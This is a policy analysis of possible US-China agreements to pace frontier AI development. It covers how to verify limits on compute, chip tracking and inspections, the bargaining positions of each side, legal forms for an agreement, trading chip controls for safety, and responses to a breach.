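Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that open research can detect sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The figure comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres. The classifier found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

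Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the figure rests on this single analysis. A more thorough search might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in published research. But the estimate assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest of these would be hard to hide.

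Electricity use provides a second clue, because a data centre draws almost the same amount of power day and night. Some factories and cryptocurrency mines do too, so an analyst would still have to rule those out. By one estimate, only 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world exceed 10 megawatts, though this probably undercounts Chinese ones. A 100-kilowatt site would be harder to pick out, because it uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those.

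### What a site at the edge of detection could train

The largest Chinese training run known as of October 2026 used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A site with 10,000 H100s could match that in about two months and perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

Whether this is a problem for the pledge depends on where the drafters set the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals from 2025 to ban training runs above a fixed size: MIRI's draft and those by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre.

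| Cap on a training run | Proposed by | Time in which 10,000 H100s reach it | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI | 3 days | 290 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 29 days | 2,900 |
| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | about 8 years | 290,000 |

Satellites would be a good check on the highest cap, because exceeding it within 100 days would take 29 times as many chips as the smallest site that open research can reliably find has. They would be a poor check on the two lower caps, because a site well below that size could exceed either one in the same time.

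A limit on a country's total computing power is less sensitive to small hidden sites. If China were allowed a million H100-equivalents, an undeclared site with 10,000 would put it only 1 percent over the limit.

### Counting and tracking chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. That memory comes from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

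Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which monitors would register each chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse transfers to unmonitored sites, and production would stop at any factory where monitors could not follow the chips.

Chips already in use are difficult to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owned them, but identified the data centres for only 15 percent of the total, partly because it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. Sales records are therefore more useful for showing how much computing power a company has than for ruling out a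 secret site.

Future chips could report their location. A set of servers would send a signal to the chip and measure how long the reply took. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is less than about 150 kilometres from the server. The reply needs a digital signature so that the server can identify the chip. Scher and Thiergart think the main security problem is protecting the secret key used for that signature, and that chips would probably have to become more resistant to tampering first.

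Monitors would also need access to Chinese chip factories, which American and allied records do not cover. Chinese companies rent chips abroad, so the host countries would have to supply figures too.

### Inspectors and witnesses

Each government could begin by declaring its large data centres and the number of chips in each. Inspectors from the other side would then visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart say this could start immediately because it needs no new technology. However, both militaries and most AI companies would dislike giving inspectors that much access.

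The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model for suspicious sites that are not on the list, because it lets member countries request an inspection of any facility at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever used this right. From the first SALT treaty onwards, the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of observation. A similar clause would expose few additional secrets, since the United States and China already watch each other from space.

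People who work on a secret project may also report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial offences 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar reward for AI, perhaps with asylum for the person's family. Baker and colleagues think such programmes are almost ready to use but cannot say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A Chinese engineer who reported a military project to foreigners would take a far greater risk than an American bank employee who reported a financial offence.

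### Checking what known chips are doing

An inspector who has counted the chips still does not know whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to find out. Security features inside the chips could record what they compute, separate devices could monitor the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure how much power the chips use. Inspectors would then compare the results with what the developer had declared.

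Features inside the chip provide the most information, but each side would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and companies might have to replace chips that are not secure enough. Companies can add external devices to existing hardware. In one design, a secure processor sits beside the AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors could check the recordings later, but the recordings would not cover undeclared sites.

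Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, groups of 128 chips have fast connections within each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections are enough for sending answers, but large-scale training requires the groups to repeatedly exchange updates to the model's weights. One full update can be as large as the weights file itself and could take days to send. The same limit would make the weights harder to steal, so it could support two pledges.

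To check a declared training run more thoroughly, inspectors could repeat parts of it:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights, together with the code and data used since the last save.
2. Inspectors choose some of these stretches at random.
3. They repeat each one in a data centre that both sides trust and check that it produces the saved weights.
4. They add up the computing power used for all the declared work and compare the total with what the chips could have done.

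Inspectors would have to repeat only a small part of a run. If 5 percent of the stretches were false, a random sample of 60 would include at least one false stretch 95 percent of the time. For a run divided into 1,000 stretches, that means repeating 6 percent of the work. Inspectors would have to allow for small differences between the original and repeated results, because chips can round numbers differently each time they run the same program.

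The final step depends on the size of the cap. If inspectors could not account for 3 percent of what a site with 10,000 H100s did in 100 days, the missing work would be about 10^24 FLOP, enough for a run at MIRI's limit. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the same gap would hardly matter.

Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both governments trust "a tall order", since it would hold the most valuable secrets of both countries' companies. IFP mentions that a trusted AI system could instead inspect the confidential material, report only whether the developer had kept the agreement, and then erase its memory. Both sides would first have to agree on which system to trust.

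Most of these methods still need years of research. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually be confident in them, but that it will probably be possible to defeat the devices until engineers have built and tested better versions. IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on such technology. It proposes a competition in which teams sign mock agreements, run real AI workloads on small clusters and win prizes for breaking the rules undetected or for catching others. Until such work succeeds, IFP expects an agreement to depend on intrusive inspections and intelligence agencies.

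### Why limits on research are harder to check

Better training methods weaken any fixed limit on compute, which is why MIRI also wants to restrict research. Scher, who works there, examined how governments could check such a restriction. He cites a study of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these methods with fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP. Scher knows of no way to find all computing clusters of that size, which is less than a thousandth of what methods in open research can reliably detect.

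Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers need more computing power to find out whether an idea works at scale. This gives inspectors a second chance to notice an undeclared method, if they review the code for every large training run in monitored data centres. They could catch the method's use at scale, but not the research that produced it.

Scher lists 28 possible measures, including interviews, resident auditors and software that screens a company's code. Some would give inspectors access to nearly everything a laboratory does, and he warns that governments could misuse them for surveillance or political repression. Independent tests could also reveal that a company's models had improved more than its declared work explained. Such a result would justify further investigation but wouldn't be proof, because researchers cannot predict a model's abilities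 precisely enough.

Probably only tens of thousands of people can do this research today. Inspectors could interview many of them, and a secret project would have to recruit from the same group. Inspectors would lose this advantage if AI systems took over the research, because a secret project would then need only chips and a capable model. Scher is unsure how easily governments could check a research ban.

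### Who could run the checks

Neither government now has an institution that could check whether the pledges are kept. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that, in both capitals, the people who know how to test models usually have no authority to decide what happens to those models, and the officials with that authority lack the technical skills.

In Washington, most of the testing expertise is at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily let CAISI test their models, but it cannot stop a release. Its position is also insecure. The White House forced out its new head after four days in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its test results. Any pause was partial or temporary, since CAISI later published results for Kimi K3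 with its British counterpart.

The National Security Agency (NSA) has more influence and more expertise in cyberattacks, but Beijing probably wouldn't welcome inspectors from an American spy agency. The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

Under the executive order of June 2026, national security agencies must work with CAISI to develop a classified test of cyber abilities. A classified test may suit American purposes, but China cannot promise to stay below a threshold it isn't allowed to see, so the two governments would need a separate test they could share.

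China's internet regulator, which reviews public AI services, has more direct power but specialises in online content and data. The China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's nearest equivalent to CAISI, is a network of existing institutes and does not test models itself, though some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another member with testing expertise, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US trade blacklist, which would complicate joint work.

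The Chinese officials most likely to negotiate are from the foreign and commerce ministries, which cannot give orders to the armed forces or the security services. An inspection of a military data centre would therefore need a decision from the top leadership, even if the ministries had agreed to it.

The Asia Society suggests starting with dangers that neither country wants to spread to others, above all biological and nuclear weapons. It considers cyberattacks a more sensitive subject, citing reported Chinese hacking of American infrastructure, the distillation of American models and long-standing American concern about the theft of intellectual property. The two sides might therefore have to learn to compare test results in another field before they do so for the pledge on cyber releases. The Asia Society expects that setting up testing, political oversight and the first joint measures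 will take at least one to two years.

### When a partial check is enough

Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that has advised the US government on AI risks, thinks the verification technology is not ready. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he says that if the two presidents ordered a halt after a disaster, Washington could not be confident that China had stopped.

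That is a strong objection to a complete halt, where even a small secret project might matter. Under a more modest agreement, the checks need to catch only violations large enough to bring a real advantage. IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth about 13 months, so each doubling is worth a little over three months and an extra 10 percent about two weeks. If China had a million H100-equivalents, it would need a secret site with 100,000 more to gain two weeks, and a site that large would be hard to hide.

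A secret project would also gain less from copying others as it approached the frontier. ChinaTalk estimates that learning from American developers now saves Chinese developers about seven months.

This argument works best for a limit on total computing power. It is weaker for a cap on each training run, because a hidden site with 100,000 H100s could use all of them to train one model. In 100 days, the site could perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations, around 17 times as many as the largest known Chinese run.

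The argument does not work for stolen weights, because a thief can take an entire model in one undetected theft. If that model could do AI research by itself, the thief's advantage might keep growing even after the developer fixed its security. Evidence found a year later could identify the thief but would not restore the developer's lead.

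## What each side would want in return, and what follows a breach

China would give up more than the United States under most of the four pledges, so it would probably ask for something in return. The two governments want mostly different things. Before the September summit, American officials wanted help against AI-directed cyberattacks and wanted companies in both countries to share information on threats. They also planned to complain about distillation, according to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a newsletter article that draws on Nikkei and Reuters. China's clearest request was for looser export controls, and it had separately asked for access to the fast memory that AI chips need.

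Chips are therefore the obvious thing for Washington to offer in return. Specialists disagree about whether it should, and some think the two governments should not bargain over safety at all.

### Beijing's conditions

Around the start of September, China's state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers read as Beijing's terms for the talks. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, describes two conditions in the post, that the talks separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition" and that Washington first prove that any rules bind American companies too. CCTV singled out Anthropic and asked why the United States did not investigate and audit its own companies before asking China to restrict its models.

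The first condition would affect the four pledges very differently. A ban on releasing dangerous hacking tools concerns security by almost any definition, but a promise not to match the leading American models seems to concern the kind of competition that CCTV wants to keep out of the talks.

The Center for American Progress thinks the United States already meets most of the second condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Washington has also held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI while leaving Chinese open models alone. But the federal government has not published its framework for reviewing models, and Beijing is unlikely to accept secret rules as proof.

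Chinese academics have said more about what they would accept. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants reciprocity and a narrow scope, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She says China would not join risk assessments or follow compliance rules "defined unilaterally by the US". She lists cyberattacks, loss of control and the protection of critical infrastructure among the suitable subjects, and warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Her position is compatible with a pledge on cyber releases, but much less so with one on publication or compute.

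Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggests technical exchanges on testing and joint exercises instead. Neither academic speaks for the government, but Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, does. Before the May summit, he called for a "race to the top" on safety without naming any limits.

Beijing may also see American restraint as a benefit in itself. The Center for American Progress argues that a runaway AI could cause nationwide chaos and threaten the Communist Party's rule. The Center thinks the party probably fears a rushed American model more than a Chinese one, because the party believes it has Chinese companies under control. This is an outsider's guess about the leadership's thinking. If it is right, Washington could offer limits on its own companies and information about its safety measures as part of its side of the deal.

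### Four forms of agreement

The same promise can take a weak or a strong legal form. The approvals below are based on each country's constitution and current practice. Matching pledges to legal forms is a judgement about what each form can support.

| Form | Pledges it suits | Approval in Washington | Approval in Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| parallel national statements | cyber releases; not publishing stolen weights | the president | the top leadership |
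| exchange of testing methods | groundwork for the pledges on publication and cyber releases | the White House and the agencies involved | the ministries, with the leadership's consent |
| political commitment | theft, publication and cyber releases | the president, though new laws may be necessary to carry it out | the top leadership, then ministry rules |
| binding treaty | compute | two-thirds of the senators voting | the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress |

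With parallel statements, each government announces its own policy and neither owes the other anything. MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons this way. Biden and Xi each already wanted humans to decide whether to use the weapons, so their officials negotiated only when and where to say so. The November understanding on military AI is similar, because it exists only in separate accounts, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents together.

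The two countries could exchange testing methods without a new law, but they would need to send suitable people. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the poor result in Geneva partly on mismatched delegations. The Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into trade complaints.

A political commitment, like the 2015 promise on commercial hacking, needs no vote in either legislature, and the next president can drop it without one. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that if American companies carried out such a commitment by agreeing to slow down together, this could count as an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output. Existing exemptions give only partial protection, so Congress might have to pass a new one.

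A treaty suits the compute pledge because the pledge would have to outlast a presidency and inspectors would need a legal right to enter private data centres. Senate approval would take 67 votes if all 100 senators voted, so the treaty would need support from both parties. Congress could instead approve a binding agreement by ordinary majorities in both chambers, as it did in 1972 with the interim SALT agreement on missiles. In China, the Standing Committee is unlikely to reject anything the party leadership has accepted.

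A treaty is unlikely soon. Trump opposed global AI rules on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) also considers a sweeping agreement unlikely but sees a possible opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

### Whether to bargain over safety at all

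MacCarthy and Schonander want officials to regularly exchange what they know about a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Each government would then decide for itself what to do, without negotiation. MacCarthy and Schonander take the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank. Under this approach, neither government would adopt a safety measure only because the other did so or offered something in return.

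One attraction is that a breakdown in the trade talks would be less likely to undo the safety measures. Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that working in parallel lets each country see what the other is doing. It says the United States could learn from how China labels AI-generated content and regulates companion chatbots, without copying its controls on speech.

Some useful measures work without a bargain. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their research on keeping AI under control. It thinks the United States might gain even if it published alone, because Chinese developers could build the methods into open models that people everywhere use.

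Parallel action, in which each government acts without a promise from the other, can cover only what both already have reason to do. Neither intelligence service has reason to stop copying the other side's models, and China has no reason to stay behind in AI. The pledges on theft and compute would therefore require an exchange of promises. A pledge on cyber releases might not require one, because criminals threaten both countries.

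Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, wants more than an exchange of views. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as wanting agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He would keep tightening export controls and leave them out of the safety talks. This approach protects the American lead but gives Beijing little reason to agree. McGuire said in September that neither country had much reason to accept limits.

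Triolo has proposed that the dialogue define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biological security, military escalation, model theft and the use of AI by non-state actors. His list covers theft and cyberattacks, and it touches on publication because non-state actors such as criminals can download open models, but it leaves out compute. A political commitment would be enough for most of these red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander think even this is more than the next phase of talks can achieve, and would wait until the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

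The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to take up pacing directly. It proposed five results:

- an emergency line for AI dangers
- a shared definition of a genuine security threat
- a working group on pacing with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration in favour of publishing safety research
- a statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control

The September summit produced the emergency line and set a date for more talks, though not specifically on pacing. The definition matters most for the four pledges, because without it either government could call any limit an attack on its industry.

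On 8 September, Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress notes that this reason would no longer apply if China agreed to slow down too, though he might still object for other reasons.

### Trading chip controls for a slower race

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the view that China will never accept permanent second place. It uses "throttling" for the American policy of holding China back by restricting its access to chips. To "trade throttling for pacing" is to give up that policy in return for a mutual slowdown.

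Under the proposal, the United States would keep restricting China's access to chips if China refuses to slow down. If China agrees, both countries would slow frontier development and Washington would lift the restrictions. Dog Shirt Daily's *Yeah, No* quotes the two scholars' admission that Chinese AI could then quickly catch up and even take the lead. They think accepting parity is "likely the price of doing an AI safety deal".

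Goldstein and Salib would give up the American lead in exchange for a Chinese slowdown. This is nearly the reverse of Amodei's plan, which uses chip controls to preserve that lead so that the US can slow down safely.

How much China would concede depends on how much the controls hurt it. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the American research firm Rhodium Group, compares two American policies. In one, Chinese companies may rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the other, Washington strictly enforces its limits on renting and smuggling and stops sales of the H200 chip. The table gives Rhodium's projected ratio of American to Chinese computing power in 2030. The months are a rough conversion based on IFP's estimate that a 16-fold advantage is worth about 13 months.

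| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| supervised renting | 5 to 1 (7.5 months) | 3 to 1 (5 months) |
| strict controls | 17 to 1 (13 months) | 5 to 1 (7.5 months) |

The choice of policy is worth almost six months to China if its own chip factories do badly, but only about two and a half months if they do well. The conversion is crude, because Rhodium compares whole countries while IFP compares leading developers, but it suggests that Washington's offer loses value as Chinese chipmakers improve. Washington should therefore want to trade soon, while Beijing may prefer to wait.

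### How critical minerals weaken the threat

Beijing can also threaten to restrict exports of rare earths. It did restrict them in 2025 in response to American trade measures, and on 30 October the two sides agreed to a freeze. Washington suspended a rule that extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and Beijing paused the mineral controls, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025).

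GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* calls the Chinese retaliation that year massive and effective, and says Trump backed down. *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) likewise attributes the softer American policy that followed to fear of the mineral controls.

The November 2026 chip rule shows that Washington can still act. Bessent had pushed for it for months against advisers who wanted to avoid a trade fight, and he prevailed hours before Trump left for Asia, according to the L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Megaspeed was under investigation at the time for supplying restricted chips to Chinese customers.

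The rule does not apply inside the United States, so Chinese companies could move their rentals from Malaysia to Virginia, as McGuire points out in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. GZERO Media thinks officials designed the rule to avoid antagonising China too much.

A threat to keep the present controls is therefore credible, but a threat to tighten them much further is less so. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would tighten them by stopping the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron from selling China their older chipmaking machines. Programmable Mutter's *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* quotes a New Yorker article saying that China might respond to such a ban by withholding rare earths. Rhodium thinks fear of retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will probably keep Washington on a muddled course between the firm's two scenarios.

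Goldstein and Salib's plan also needs Beijing to believe that the restrictions would end if it agreed to slow down. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and GZERO Media expects lawmakers to add export controls to the annual defence bill. Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress 30 days to review and possibly block each licence for advanced chips (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump is less able to deliver what he promises. This Congress makes the threat of restrictions more believable, but it also makes the offer to lift them less believable unless lawmakers approve the deal themselves.

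### "Chips for safety" as a worked exchange

A smaller trade would leave most controls in place and offer China a limited number of chips in return for one specific promise. China can already buy some American chips, so this offer would be a weak incentive. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue, according to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026). Since January 2026 officials have judged H200 licences case by case. According to Esposito and Sergi, the conditions are testing in the United States, a cap on shipments to China at half of Nvidia's American sales, and a 25 percent tariff.

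A House committee found that by May 2026 Washington had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Beijing has little reason to accept limits on its AI industry in exchange for chips that Washington has already approved.

Beijing's attitude to American chips is a further difficulty. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that Washington was getting little in return for chips that China did not even want. This is only half true, because the Chinese government discourages purchases while Chinese companies go to great trouble to rent and smuggle the chips. Memory or chipmaking machines would appeal to Beijing more, but Washington could never undo the help they gave Chinese factories.

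Rented computing power is a better thing to offer China in return, because the cloud company can switch it off. It is also valuable to China. ChinaTalk estimates that renting abroad supplied two-fifths of China's AI computing power before the November rule. Losing all of it would set China back by a little over two months, by IFP's conversion of computing power into time. That rule lets a large provider rent Chinese companies the equivalent of only about 800 H100s without a licence. That many chips would take about two years to match the largest known Chinese training run.

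An exchange could look like this. Suppose China has the equivalent of a million H100s.

1. Washington licenses American cloud companies to rent Chinese developers another 250,000, in data centres where American staff can monitor their use.
2. No developer may use more than 5,000 of them for one training run. In 100 days, 5,000 H100s perform about 1.75 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than the largest known Chinese run.
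3. In return, Beijing tests its most capable models before publication and withholds those that fail.
4. If a Chinese company publishes a model that failed or skipped the tests, Washington suspends the licences.

China would have a quarter more computing power, which would shorten the American lead by about one month. In return, the United States would get some protection from the publication of a dangerous model. This seems a reasonable trade if the tests work, but the cap would be hard to enforce because several developers could pool their results or use the chips to produce training data for a larger model at home.

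MacCarthy and Schonander reject any such trade, and Sheehan's parallel approach excludes it by design. If safety talks depended on chips, any dispute over chips would become a dispute in the safety talks too. Rewarding a promise would also give Beijing an incentive to hold back safety measures until Washington offered something for them. McGuire would object for another reason: the exchange would use the gap that allows rentals inside the United States, which he wants to close.

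Washington could put the tests into each company's licence instead of into an agreement between governments. Alibaba and ByteDance have already commented, through Nvidia, on the draft conditions for H200 sales, so Chinese companies are willing to discuss such terms. But news of their comments added to concerns that Washington was too accommodating of Chinese interests, and a company could not promise much if its government objected.

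### When keeping the deal is better for both

The table gives illustrative scores for a hypothetical three-year pledge to slow frontier development. Each country gets a score for every quarter, with the American score listed first, and higher scores are better. The middle column counts only a country's advantage over its rival. The last column subtracts two points from both countries whenever either races ahead, because an AI out of control would harm both.

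| What the countries do | Only advantage counts | Shared danger counts too |
|---|---|---|
| both keep the pledge | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| only the United States keeps it | 0, 4 | −2, 2 |
| only China keeps it | 4, 0 | 2, −2 |
| both break it | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

If countries care only about advantage, each does better in any single quarter by cheating. Over the whole period, whether cheating is better depends on how quickly the other side notices. A country that keeps the pledge for all 12 quarters gets 36 points. A country that cheats gets 4 points a quarter until the other side finds out and stops complying, and 1 point a quarter after that.

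With these numbers, cheating brings 18 points if the other side notices after two quarters and 39 if it notices after nine. Cheating is worthwhile only if detection takes more than eight quarters. A large new data centre would probably become visible well before then, but an intelligence service might never detect the theft of model weights.

If both governments take the shared danger into account, each does better by keeping the pledge as long as the other does, even for a single quarter. But a government that expects the other to cheat would still cheat too, since it would score −1 by cheating and −2 by keeping the pledge. Talks, inspections and openness about safety work would then matter because they change what each side expects the other to do.

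The real scores may not be symmetrical. If the United States could slow down alone and keep its lead, as ChinaTalk thinks likely, complying alone would hurt it less than the table assumes, and it should not concede much for a Chinese promise. China has no such lead, which gives it another reason to ask for something in return.

### Answering a breach

The injured government can protest privately, accuse the other publicly, impose sanctions or suspend its own matching promise. Suspending the promise would often hurt the country that did it, even though it sounds like the fairest response.

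| Pledge | First response | Stronger response | Effect of suspending the matching promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| theft of weights | private protest, then public accusation if the evidence allows | blacklist companies that run the stolen model | limited, since many of China's strongest models are already public |
| publication | public accusation with test results | bar websites from hosting the model; suspend rented chips | harmful, since a second dangerous model would help the same criminals |
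| compute | private request to explain the site | tighten chip controls | credible, since both can resume building |
| cyber releases | warning through the incident channel and a demand to withdraw the model | blacklist the developer; suspend rented chips | harmful, for the same reason as publication |

A private protest is the least disruptive response, and it gives the other government a chance to correct a company's mistake. Before the Shenzhen summit, an official told the L.A. Times that Bessent would raise the Nvidia affair in his own meetings, while Trump would probably not mention it to Xi. This avoided a quarrel between the presidents, but a complaint may carry little weight if a leader declines to make it himself.

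Public accusation is also a credible response to a breach. Three American agencies named Chinese companies over distillation in September 2026, the month of Xi's visit to Washington. The accuser can release test results for a published model, but often could not publish its evidence that weights were stolen, so some accusations would have to remain vague.

Sanctions on the Chinese government are the least believable threat. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration imposed no new sanctions or export controls in response to Chinese cyberespionage, because it feared upsetting the trade truce. Washington would risk its supply of rare earths over a stolen model only if the model were very valuable.

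Penalties on individual companies are more likely. According to Rhodium, the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November, though it had stalled the measure for months before the scandal. ChinaTalk argues that export controls need a "BNP Paribas moment", referring to the French bank that agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for violating American sanctions. A company that ran stolen weights or published a banned model might fear a penalty of that size more than a diplomatic protest.

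China could also punish a breach. If the United States exceeded its limit on training or restored chip controls it had agreed to lift, Beijing could stop mineral exports or let its developers publish without tests. It has less direct power over American companies because it does not allow most of their models. MacCarthy reports that Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that would let the United States monitor them.

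Suspension works best for compute because each side can match the other's excess. If inspectors found an undeclared Chinese site with 50,000 H100s, the United States could raise its own limit by the same amount until the site closed. This would keep the response proportional to the violation and leave the rest of the pledge in force. The agreement should also separate the pledges, so that a dispute about stolen weights would not free companies to release hacking tools. It should exempt the incident channel from any suspension, because the two governments would need it most after an accusation.
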